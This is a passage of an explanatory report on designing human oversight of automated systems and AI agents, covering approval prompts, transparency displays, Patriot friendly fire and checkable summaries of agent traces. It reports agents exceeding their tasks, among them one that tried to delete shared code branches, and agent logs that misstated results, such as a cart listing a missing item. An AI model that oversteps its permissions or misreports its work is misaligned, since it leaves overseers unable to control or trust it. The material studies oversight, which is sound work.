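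It is less clear why this group approved more when asked. People who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompts, so those who did may have been more permissive, but that can't fully explain the difference. For spending, 31 of the 35 people in this group chose "ask", and 19 of those 31 bought the lounge pass, compared with 11 of the 34 people who were asked to approve every action. Even if the other four had all refused, 54% of the group would have bought it, against 32%. Having written rules may have made people feel protected already, but the experiment can't show this.

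Some of the "overreach" may also have been welcome, since nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Without that action, the approval rates are still 61% for participants who set their own rules and 32% for those asked to approve every action. A bigger limitation is that no real money or messages were at stake. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar in the original sample, which had only 16 people in that group.

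Total time didn't differ reliably between writing rules and approving everything. By Yan's figures, the rules took about 31 seconds to set up and saved about 45 seconds of answering prompts during the day, so the saving would grow with use. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so designers can't treat that feeling as evidence of protection.

### Patriot and collision avoidance

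A short deadline can leave an operator with only a veto over a life-or-death decision, as with Patriot, a US air-defence missile system. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot from the late 1970s, described its semi-automatic and automatic modes in a report for the think tank CNAS (2017). In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it in the short time available.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Friendly fire made up 18% of Patriot's engagements in that campaign, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. MIT Technology Review reported that a Pentagon advisory panel wrote that "the operating protocol was largely automatic" and that operators were trained to trust the software. However, the UK government inquiry into the Tornado said the Patriot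 crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, which sounds closer to approval than to a veto. In both accounts, the operators had little time and were strongly encouraged to accept the system's decisions.

The British inquiry concluded that the crew would probably have seen the system reclassify the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. But they had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training hadn't focused on recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the US. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing that said officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had faded. US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing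 procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

Requiring several people to approve a decision adds little protection if they all rely on the same faulty information. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two missile batteries and a command centre all mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile before U.S. missiles shot it down.

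Pilots also learn to trust a machine when they have seconds to act, with much better results. Airliners carry a system that tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft and, if it predicts a collision, tells the pilot to climb or descend. The instruction typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, and pilots train to begin the manoeuvre within about five. They follow it even if an air traffic controller says the opposite, unless it would itself endanger the aircraft. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, the system told one aircraft to climb and another to descend. The crew told to climb followed a controller's order to descend instead, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

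The main difference is in the consequences of a mistake. An unnecessary climb uses some fuel, while ignoring a correct instruction can kill everyone on board, so the best policy is to follow almost every instruction. With Patriot, firing at the wrong target and failing to fire at the right one can both kill. Its operators had to distinguish right targets from wrong ones without the time or information to do so. Collision avoidance is also a narrower problem, in which both aircraft report their position and their systems coordinate. A designer who wants operators to follow a system without checking needs evidence that it is reliable in the conditions where they will use it, and its false alarms must do little harm.

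### Where human judgement belongs

Many people hold that a person must make each consequential decision. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) gives a good reason for this. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser judges whether the military could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser judges whether it should. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or lose the cooperation of a local community. No fixed rule can determine when a strike is worth such harm, so limits set in advance can't fully replace the policy adviser's judgement.

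The evidence supports keeping consequential decisions with people, but it doesn't show that an approval step is enough, since the Patriot crew and the testers who approved dangerous commands also made decisions. Where staff read an outdated database, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike, another approval would have changed little. Only a small number of decisions should therefore count as consequential, so that each gets enough time and a source of information besides the machine. Summers also argues that the current form of oversight can't survive at machine speed, and that governments should redesign it by agreeing now which judgements stay human.

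An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, argues that people are too slow to make each decision in some contests, with cyber defence as its main example. According to an industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack using it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. If an attacker's AI can exploit a flaw in minutes, the attack may succeed before a person has finished reviewing the repair. On this view, people should apply their judgement earlier, by setting the limits within which the system acts. The piece applies this only to a specific class of decisions and accepts that people should keep making most others.

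Collision avoidance shows that the idea can work, but it failed with Patriot in 2003, when automatic operation that the advisory panel said was designed for heavy missile attacks was used among many friendly aircraft. Yan's participants set few firm limits (only 26 of their 140 rules were "allow" or "never"), though professionals with weeks to write and test rules might do better than people who spent half a minute. The tracker's figures show that defenders have less time, but not that unreviewed repairs do less damage than late ones.

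The piece also argues that a reviewer adds little unless they repeat the AI's work, which defeats the purpose of using the AI. That overlooks the officer, who can notice the missing wind without repeating the work.

The remaining option is to slow the machine to a pace at which people can review its work, as Bainbridge proposed for cases where someone insists that operators check the details. Speed often has no value, for example when an agent tidies an archive. A pause would probably have saved the Tornado, and people in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment used advice more accurately under the longer time limit. But slowing down isn't possible when outside events set the deadline, as with an incoming missile. It also doesn't make people read. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt when they had to approve every action, and still let through 40% of the overreach.

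Much of this dispute therefore depends on what makes a decision urgent. If outside events set the deadline, people have to do most of their thinking beforehand. If the decision is urgent only because the software acts quickly, the designer can hold the action until someone has reviewed it.

### Assigning a decision to a mode

The designer can work through each type of action in this order:

1. Find out what happens if the action waits. If waiting does no harm, the time budget can be as long as the review needs.
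2. Check whether someone can undo the action, and whether anyone would notice a mistake soon enough to do so. Test the undo function before relying on it.
3. Estimate the worst plausible harm from acting wrongly and from not acting.
4. Choose a mode from the table.
5. Multiply the number of decisions by the review time. If the load exceeds about 80%, let fixed rules or a filter handle the routine cases and send people only the exceptions.

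| Situation | Mode | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, low stakes | Limits set in advance | It runs |
| Easy to undo or cancel, moderate stakes | Veto that expires | It runs |
| Hard to undo or high stakes, enough time | Approval of the action or plan | It waits |
| Hard to undo or high stakes, too little time, safe to do nothing | A limit that forbids it | It doesn't run |
| Hard to undo or high stakes, too little time, dangerous to do nothing | Narrow, tested limits and prior training | It runs within the limits |

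Suppose the coastguard station has an office agent that writes a report after each search. It reads files, sends messages and deletes old records.

Reading a weather log changes nothing, so the agent can do it within limits set in advance. Claude Code likewise reads files without asking. The agent should be barred from medical and personnel files, because nobody can take back private information once the agent has passed it on. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98% of practitioners were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, but 62% would never give an agent sensitive data.

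A message is easy to cancel before it is sent but hard to undo afterwards. A routine report to a neighbouring station can go out after a one-minute countdown if nobody objects, an approach Yan suggests for reversible actions. A message to a missing person's family should wait for approval, however long that takes. Yan also suggests that after repeated approvals for one recipient, the system could propose a standing rule. The user should have to confirm the rule, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, as Salerno and colleagues warn.

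Deleting records permanently can't be undone and is almost never urgent, so the agent should wait for approval and keep the records if nobody answers. The officer needs to approve the actual list of records, because a general instruction can cover more than the person meant. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project, and the agent tried to delete copies on a shared server when the user may have meant only local ones. If the station instead moves deleted records to an archive for 30 days and checks that it can restore them, deletion becomes easy to undo. The agent could then delete routine duplicates without asking first, and the officer would have a month to veto the deletion.

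## Which parts of a plan to show

Suppose a coastguard officer has 25 seconds to decide whether to approve a search plan. The software could display the route, the scores used to choose it, the weather data considered, the fuel expected to remain and the uncertainty in each figure. The officer can't read all of this in time, so the designer needs to know which parts lead to better decisions.

### The SAT model

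Eight of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed divide up the information using the SAT model, which comes from a US Army Research Laboratory report, *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). The model sets out what an interface should show about an agent to support each of the three levels of situation awareness. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing and proposes to do. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers the outcome it expects, the chance of success and the uncertainty of the projection. Some experiments add the uncertainty as a separate, fourth step.

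For one coastguard plan, the officer might read:

| Level | On the screen |
|---|---|
| 1: action and plan | Send the aerial vehicle to area C by the northern route, leaving now |
| 2: reasoning | Arrives in 9 minutes, against 21 for the surface vehicle. Arrival time makes up 60% of the score. Conditions counted: rain |
| 3: projected outcome | Searches 90% of area C and returns with 20% of its fuel |
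| 3: uncertainty | Fuel on return between 12% and 28%, because consumption varies from flight to flight |

Suppose the software has overlooked a headwind. Level 1 doesn't show this, so the officer would have to notice the wind symbol on the map and work out the fuel without help. The projection of 20% looks reassuring, but the software calculated both it and the range around it from the same incomplete data, so both are wrong. The officer can see the omission only at Level 2, where the list of conditions doesn't include the wind shown on the map.

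Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator with little time may need only the proposed action (Level 1) and the projected outcome (Level 3). Showing only these saves reading time, and it works if the software's inputs are complete or if the officer knows the aircraft well enough to doubt the 20% figure. But it leaves out Level 2, the line most likely to reveal a missing condition.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that transparency gives operators more to read. They propose to offset this by having the display do the arithmetic and by using graphics in place of text. In one design they describe, from Kilgore and Voshell, a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle can arrive, and its opacity shows how well its equipment suits the task. An operator can then see at a glance why the software did not choose the nearest vehicle. In another, a grid of blocks represents the fuel tank, and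 a red line marks the level at which the vehicle must refuel.

Chen and colleagues also say that they don't expect transparency to increase trust. Seeing more of an unreliable system should make people trust it less. The aim is for operators to use the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which corresponds to high hit and correct rejection rates. Many of the experiments also report trust ratings, but by this standard a higher rating is not an improvement in itself.

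### The IMPACT experiments

The US military project IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies) developed a planner for defending a base with air, ground and sea vehicles. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016) reports the project's first experiment, in which an agent offered a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Every participant did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The first level gave basic information about the plans, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third added its projections and their uncertainty.

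In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Participants could catch the mistake only by comparing the plan with that information. The coastguard officer has to do the same after a phone call about a fishing boat that isn't in the software.

Performance, trust and usability ratings improved with each level of transparency. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, participants accepted more of the correct plans and rejected more of the wrong ones. Response time did not increase, and neither did workload, which was assessed with eye-movement measures as well as participants' own ratings. These results are unusually favourable, because earlier research had found that transparency improved performance but made decisions slower and more effortful.

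However, each participant's correct rejection rate at each level was based on only three wrong plans, so it could only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1. The third level added projections and uncertainty together, so its results can't show which of the two helped.

A second experiment with a similar base-defence task came closer to isolating the effect of showing uncertainty. One display showed basic information, a second added reasoning, and a third also added the uncertainties in the plan. People again chose correctly more often when the display showed more, but van de Merwe and colleagues report that people also took longer, unlike in the first experiment.

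*Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, which discusses two studies of people supervising uncrewed vehicles, reports that transparency improved performance, usability and trust, but that showing uncertainty could harm usability and trust. In *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), trust rose with transparency but stopped rising once the interface included uncertainty. Lower trust may be appropriate when a plan really is uncertain, but lower usability is harder to justify because an operator with 25 seconds can't spend ten of them working out what a symbol means.

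### More good plans accepted, no more bad plans caught

The results of the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues are more precise, because each student judged 25 bad plans with each display. Both displays showed the vehicles' scores, the weights and the map symbols. The less transparent one, roughly Level 1, added only how heavily the Recommender weighted each score.

The more transparent interface, roughly Levels 1 to 3, also marked which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each score and showed its calculations as bar graphs. Each bar had symbols above it for the conditions the Recommender had counted, with the amount it had added or subtracted for each. If the Recommender had missed the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph, and if it had miscalculated the rain's effect, the graph showed the wrong amount.

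These are the averages for the 64 students who saw no information about the Recommender's confidence:

| | Less transparent | More transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

(One summary table in the paper prints the hit rates for the two displays the wrong way round. The detailed results and the statistical tests agree with the figures here.)

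With the fuller display, the students made four or five more correct decisions per 100 missions, entirely because they accepted good advice more often. They caught about as many bad plans with either display.

Sensitivity (d′) still rose because it combines the two rates. Calculated from the averages, z(H) rose from 1.04 to 1.34 while z(F) barely changed, from −0.58 to −0.61, so more than 90% of the gain in d′ came from the hit rate. A designer who reported only d′ could truthfully say that people had become better at telling good plans from bad ones, but a reader would wrongly conclude that fewer bad plans got through.

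In the signal-detection model, the students' improved sensitivity would have let them reject about 82% of bad plans while still accepting 85% of good ones. Instead they became more inclined to accept plans. That was sensible on this task, where both mistakes counted equally, because the stricter cut-off would have given about 84 correct decisions per hundred instead of 86 or 87. For a coastguard station where accepting a bad plan is three times as serious as rejecting a good one, the best cut-off would mean accepting about 84% of good plans and rejecting about 84% of bad ones, and the fuller display moved people away from that point.

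A less hopeful explanation is that the graphs made good plans easier to confirm without making bad ones easier to spot. If so, telling operators to be stricter would help little. The averages are consistent with both explanations. Researchers could test between them by raising the penalty for accepting a bad plan and seeing whether people with the fuller display then reject more bad plans.

The correct rejection rate still didn't improve, which is surprising because the display showed the Recommender's mistakes. But a student had to compare the graph with the map to see that a symbol was missing, and then judge whether it changed the choice. Tatasciore and colleagues say that in two earlier experiments the benefit of transparency also came more from hits than from correct rejections. They cite another experiment, by Bhaskara and colleagues, in which transparency lowered both the correct rejection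 rate and sensitivity.

### When the advice is usually right

When a system is only 75% reliable, its frequent errors remind the operator to check it. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues varied reliability in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023). Their 193 participants each completed 120 missions, with up to 60 seconds for each, using an automated aid called the Recommender. For each participant, its information and advice were reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. Half the participants saw only the Recommender's final scores ("medium transparency"). The other half also saw which conditions it had taken into account and how much each had changed the scores.

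The fuller display raised the hit rate from 0.88 to 0.94 and cut the time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. This hit rate is stricter than the one in the 2024 experiment, because participants also had to say correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate. With medium transparency, people accepted fewer good plans from the less reliable Recommender than from the more reliable one. This difference disappeared with the fuller display, presumably because people could judge each plan on its merits instead of relying on the system's record.

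People with the fuller display rejected 76% of bad plans when the Recommender was 65% reliable, but only 65% when it was 90% reliable. With the more reliable Recommender, people with medium transparency rejected 67%, so the extra information made no real difference when failures were rare. The group with the fuller display and the more reliable Recommender also made correct decisions fastest. The researchers suspect that this group looked less closely at the graphs, but they didn't track eye movements, so they couldn't tell whether people ignored the information or misunderstood it.

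The drop from 76% to 65% is somewhat uncertain. It comes from a comparison the researchers planned in advance, but the broader test for an interaction between transparency and reliability was not significant (p = 0.12), and each person saw at most 12 bad plans with the more reliable Recommender. Still, the drop is in the direction Bainbridge's argument predicts, and it suggests that operators of a highly reliable system may not read the explanation meant to help them catch its rare failures.

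The time saving is substantial by comparison. Cutting the time per decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds lets one person handle a third more decisions, but that is far short of what a fivefold increase in plans would require.

### When extra information slows people down or misleads them

In an experiment with 34 professional ship navigators, showing more information about an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings improved their situation awareness without adding to their mental workload, but they took longer to understand the system's decisions. The navigators interpreted what the system was doing in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The four displays tested gave different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

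The difference from the vehicle experiments may be due to the task. The students had to choose between two options and could stop reading once one looked clearly better. The bar graphs also spared them mental arithmetic. The navigators had to understand the system, so each additional item gave them more to take in. Gegoff and her co-authors suggest that their own times were also fast because they used icons and graphs, where most earlier studies used text. An explanation can therefore save time if it replaces a calculation, but probably not if it adds a paragraph to read.

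More information can also make people check less. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had people supervise a simulated convoy of one crewed and two uncrewed vehicles. An agent called RoboLeader suggested detours around possible threats, and participants accepted or rejected each one while also watching for targets. Each participant had one of three levels of access to the agent's reasoning. The researchers studied complacency, here meaning accepting a detour that the participant should have rejected.

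In the first experiment, participants had information about events on their current route but none about the proposed detour. Seeing why RoboLeader recommended the detour made them less complacent. The highest level added ambiguous information, and complacency rose again. Participants also performed worse, and their trust matched the agent's reliability less well.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Access to the agent's reasoning now had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. The ambiguous information again appeared to harm performance, and decision times were shorter. One possible reason is that people who can't interpret an item assume the agent can, and so defer to it.

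The workload results from the convoy task also show that questionnaires alone can mislead. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload* (2016), people rated their workload slightly lower as they saw more of the agent's reasoning. Those ratings alone would suggest that the fullest display was the easiest to use, but physiological measures didn't match them. People were most satisfied with their own performance at the middle level of transparency, and the ambiguous information at the top level increased effort.

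On the coastguard screen, "Wind data: 6 h" would be one such item. It could mean the data are six hours old or that they cover the next six hours. Even an officer who knows they are old may not know whether to hold the launch. "Wind last measured 6 hours ago; a headwind above 20 knots would prevent return" takes longer to read, but it lets the officer check the current headwind against a limit.

### Why the reviews disagree

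Van de Merwe and colleagues started with 1,714 search results, published up to January 2021, and ended with their 17 experiments. They found an overall trend in favour of transparency, which varied with what the operator had to do:

| Operator's task | Experiments | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Judging proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions and no added workload; response times went up, down or stayed the same |
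| Supervising and stepping in | 5 | Mostly better performance, with one clear exception |
| Monitoring only | 6 | Unclear, and most did not measure performance |

The findings of two meta-analyses on transparency conflict less than they seem to. The one by Rajabiyazdi found no conclusive evidence that transparency improves task performance on average, while the one by Sargent and colleagues found a large effect on accuracy.

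The difference may be partly due to method. Van de Merwe and colleagues looked at the direction of each result because many experiments reported their statistics too poorly to combine into an average effect. This gives an experiment with 10 people about as much weight as one with 176. A meta-analysis estimates an average effect and its margin of error, and that margin can easily include zero if transparency helps with some tasks but not others. Transparency could therefore benefit people who judge proposals even if a meta-analysis reaches no conclusion about the average.

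Whether transparency improves performance also depends on how researchers define performance. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, transparency clearly helped participants accept good plans but did not help them catch bad ones. Overall accuracy combines the two, so the size of its gain depends on the share of plans that were good. The result of a review that combines these measures will likewise depend on the proportion of each.

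Researchers also disagree about what belongs at each level. The 2024 experiment included the list of conditions that the Recommender had counted in Level 2, as part of its reasoning. The 2023 experiment did not add the same list until Level 3. Comparing "Level 3" across these experiments would therefore mean comparing different displays.

The clear exception in the table comes from nuclear power. In *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full simulator. In the first two, they showed crews what individual automatic controllers and safety interlocks were doing. Crews responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations and found the work less complex. In the third, an automatic system started up the plant by itself, and separate screens showed what it was doing. Those screens brought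 no clear benefit, and crews detected fewer deviations and verified less.

The third experiment changed two things at once, so it can't show which caused the problem. The automation ran a whole procedure, so the crew had both the plant and an agent to watch. Information about the automation was also on separate screens, which may have drawn attention away from the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues consider both explanations plausible. An AI agent that carries out a long task and reports its steps in a side panel has both features, so this result may apply to it better than the favourable results from the vehicle task.

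The evidence has other weak points. Twelve of the 17 experiments tested people who were not experts in the work, and only nine measured situation awareness. One of those nine used two measures and found an improvement on only one. The reviewers also left out technical reports and other work that was not peer reviewed, where disappointing results may be more common.

There is good reason to expect that an explanation built into the main display will help operators accept sound proposals, but much less reason to expect that it will help them stop unsound ones. The case for explanations is weakest when an agent works alone while someone watches.

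### Choosing what goes on the first screen

A designer can test each item by asking which mistake it would help the officer catch. The route can show that a flight passes through closed airspace. The weights can show that the software has prioritised speed, although the officer has just learned that fuel is short. The projected outcome can show that a plan follows correctly from its inputs but still leaves a tenth of the area unsearched. The list of conditions can show that wind is missing. An item that wouldn't reveal any mistake can move to a second screen, even if officers say they like having it.

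The list of conditions needs the most work, because the vehicle experiments suggest that people don't reliably compare it with the map. Software can make that comparison. If a weather feed reports wind along the route and the planner's calculation doesn't include it, the display could put "Headwind on this route: not counted" beside the route. The check has to be separate from the planner, or it may repeat the planner's omission. None of the experiments described here tested a display like this, so the station would have to measure whether the correct rejection rate rises.

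A check of a plan's conditions covers only what a sensor or database has recorded. If the plan depends on the wind and only a lighthouse keeper knows that it has turned, the screen will show a list of conditions that looks complete even though the plan is wrong.

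## Condensing a long plan into a summary that can be checked

A search plan with one route and a few scores fits on one screen, but an agent's work often doesn't. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. Sessions with at least one recorded action averaged 65 actions. Interfaces usually show such work as a trace, a record of the agent's steps and stated reasons. Operators can't read a trace that long in half a minute, so they need a summary, and their judgement then depends on what the summary leaves out.

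### Summarising the steps or the outcome

Suppose the coastguard station's office agent has prepared a monthly letter. A process summary would read "collected the search reports, calculated the totals, wrote the letter". An outcome summary would compare the letter with the request and state that the letter covers all 14 searches and gives totals but no names.

The process summary lets an experienced officer notice that a stage is missing or that the agent used the wrong source. But it describes each step by its purpose, which is the same whether or not the step succeeded. An agent could report "Calculated the totals" whether it added up all 14 reports or skipped two. Longer plans also have more steps that can go wrong. If each of 12 steps goes right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%, even if all 12 descriptions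 sound sensible.

The outcome summary directly addresses what the officer has to decide. But it works only if the list of requirements is complete and someone has checked each one correctly, and it doesn't show how the agent reached the result.

### Three studies of people checking traces

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches at Microsoft Research with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser for a user. Each of the paper's three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

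In the first study, people used the standard trace, which lists the plan, each action and summaries of groups of actions beside screenshots of the browser. They ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and they didn't reach the right answer either.

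On a simpler task, ordering a pizza, one attempt in nine failed. The participant had also asked for two side dishes, and believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart when the browser showed only two. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive, and some didn't follow up on their doubts. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

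The second study compared three shorter designs. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes and arrows. The citation design was a short written account with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each design.

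| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

People caught the fewest errors with the flowchart, the design that focused most on process. Six of the 12 participants explained at least one mistaken "yes" by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The agent had gone to a sensible website and taken logical steps, but had carried out one of them incorrectly.

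The specification did best but took about a third longer. People using it returned to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation design, partly because they had lost track of how the agent had reached its answer. Each design had its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace in a new interface. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unclear whether it had, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement took the reader to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the standard trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

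| | Standard trace | New interface | Effect size g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, though the interval for this difference includes zero. They were hardly more accurate, and were more confident when they missed an error.

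Counts calculated from the published averages show that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. They were slightly more accurate with the new interface because they accepted all 24 right answers, compared with 22 with the other interface. In the vehicle experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants also accepted more good advice but caught no more bad advice.

With the new interface, people were also about as confident in the wrong answers they accepted as in the right ones, with average ratings of 4.8 and 4.7. With the standard trace, the averages were 3.6 for wrong answers and 5.0 for right ones. A manager who sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer would have found some of the missed errors with the standard trace, but probably not with the new interface. This is tentative, because people missed only 11 errors with each.

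The ticks may be partly responsible, because the researchers wrote the checklist by hand and followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. That may have made accuracy more similar across the two interfaces, and few people would redo the task in everyday use.

Participants particularly valued seeing what the agent had failed to find. One said that the flowchart and citation designs conveyed confidence in a result "when there really wasn't any". In the aquarium task, the line "Youth price: not found, estimated" would have exposed the error, which half of the affected participants missed.

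### Stating the combined consequence

An agent's request can look harmless if the operator sees only the next action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people make better decisions when the screen also states what that action and the earlier steps would do together. Each of the 80 unpaid volunteers decided on 12 requests, six of which were legitimate. Approving any of the other six would have broken a restriction that the user had set, and in many cases volunteers could tell this only from the earlier steps.

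Each participant used one of four interfaces. The first, a plain prompt, briefly described the next action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's restriction and a full log in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined consequence just above the buttons. It didn't label the consequence as a violation, so the participant still had to compare it with the restriction.

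| | Plain prompt | Exact action | Full log | Consequence statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension score | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the plain prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the consequence statement. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the second reduction was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise, so the statement may help a good deal or not at all.

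People with the statement also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the group averages, was 1.26 with the plain prompt, 1.60 with the log and 1.77 with the statement. Response bias (c) moved from −0.35 with the log to −0.19 with the statement, so people leaned less towards approving. In the signal-detection model, about two thirds of the fall in unsafe approvals from the log to the statement comes from this greater caution, and the other third comes from people telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones more accurately.

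The statement made no difference when a violation depended on several linked steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may compress such a chain too much, and that a diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better. In workflows of 12 steps, people with the statement approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests, compared with 20 of 60 for people with the log. These two sets of requests overlap and are too small to show where the statement helps.

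Decisions with the statement took about five seconds less than with the log, but twice as long as with the plain prompt. More than half of them would have missed a 25-second deadline. Half of the requests were unsafe, so, as in the vehicle experiments, people were probably more alert than they would be at work.

### A worked summary of a 12-step plan

Hossain and colleagues built their interface on four principles: quote the user's restriction, show the exact action, state the combined consequence, and let the reader check every claim. The office agent's monthly letter shows how these work on a longer plan. The duty officer has told the agent: "Send the neighbouring station last month's search totals. Nothing that identifies the people we searched for." The agent's plan has these steps:

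1. Open the list of last month's searches.
2. Read the 14 search reports.
3. Read the fuel log.
4. Read the weather log.
5. Copy the main entries from the reports into a working table.
6. Calculate the totals.
7. Draw a chart.
8. Open the previous month's letter.
9. Write the new letter.
10. Add the working table as an appendix.
11. Look up the neighbouring station's address.
12. Send the letter.

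The agent has completed 11 steps and asks for permission to send a letter. A process summary might read "Collected last month's data, calculated the totals and prepared the letter". This is accurate but omits that the working table includes notes from the reports, some of which contain names. The agent would break a restriction by sending the letter, although it broke none by copying the notes for its own use or adding a table to the unsent letter.

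The officer could instead see this:

| | |
|---|---|
| **Your instruction** | "Send the neighbouring station last month's search totals. Nothing that identifies the people we searched for." |
| **Waiting for approval** | Email the three-page letter to the neighbouring station's duty desk |
| **If you approve** | The station receives the totals and the notes from 12 search reports. Nine of the notes contain names. |
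| **How** | The agent copied the notes into a table (step 5) and added the table to the letter (step 10) |
| **Evidence** | Open page 3 of the letter, step 5 or step 10 |
| **Not known** | Two search reports are scanned images. The recorder can't tell whether page 3 includes names from them. |

The instruction appears word for word because a paraphrase such as "send the monthly totals" would drop the sentence that matters. The second row comes from a record of the email waiting to go out, and the approval should cover only that email. If the agent changes the letter or the address afterwards, it has to get approval again.

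The third row has to describe what the letter contains as well as where it came from. The tracking method that Hossain and colleagues used treats a new file as descended from every file that went into it. This rule is cautious, but the permitted totals descend from the search reports just as the forbidden names do, so "Built from 14 search reports" would be true of both an acceptable letter and an unacceptable one.

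The fourth row sets out the linked steps because a single statement didn't help with them in the experiment. Nobody has tested whether this version helps. The last row separates missing evidence from evidence that all is well. If the letter contained only totals, the third row should include that too ("Totals for 14 searches, no text from the reports"), because the officer can't tell from an empty row whether anything was checked.

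The summary leaves out nine of the 12 steps. The designer can leave out a step if the officer's answer would be the same without it, as with the chart and the weather log. The summary is about 100 words long and takes about 25 seconds to read at four words a second. The first three rows take about half that time, so if the officer has less time, the designer should keep those rows and put the rest behind a link.

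### Putting detail in layers

Putting part of a summary behind a link divides it into layers, so operators can read as much as they have time for. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes a layered system for the control tower at Alicante airport in Spain. The system proposes an order in which aircraft should use the single runway. It has four levels of explanation, each with a limit on how long a controller should need to understand it.

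| Level | What the controller sees | Time to take it in |
|---|---|---|
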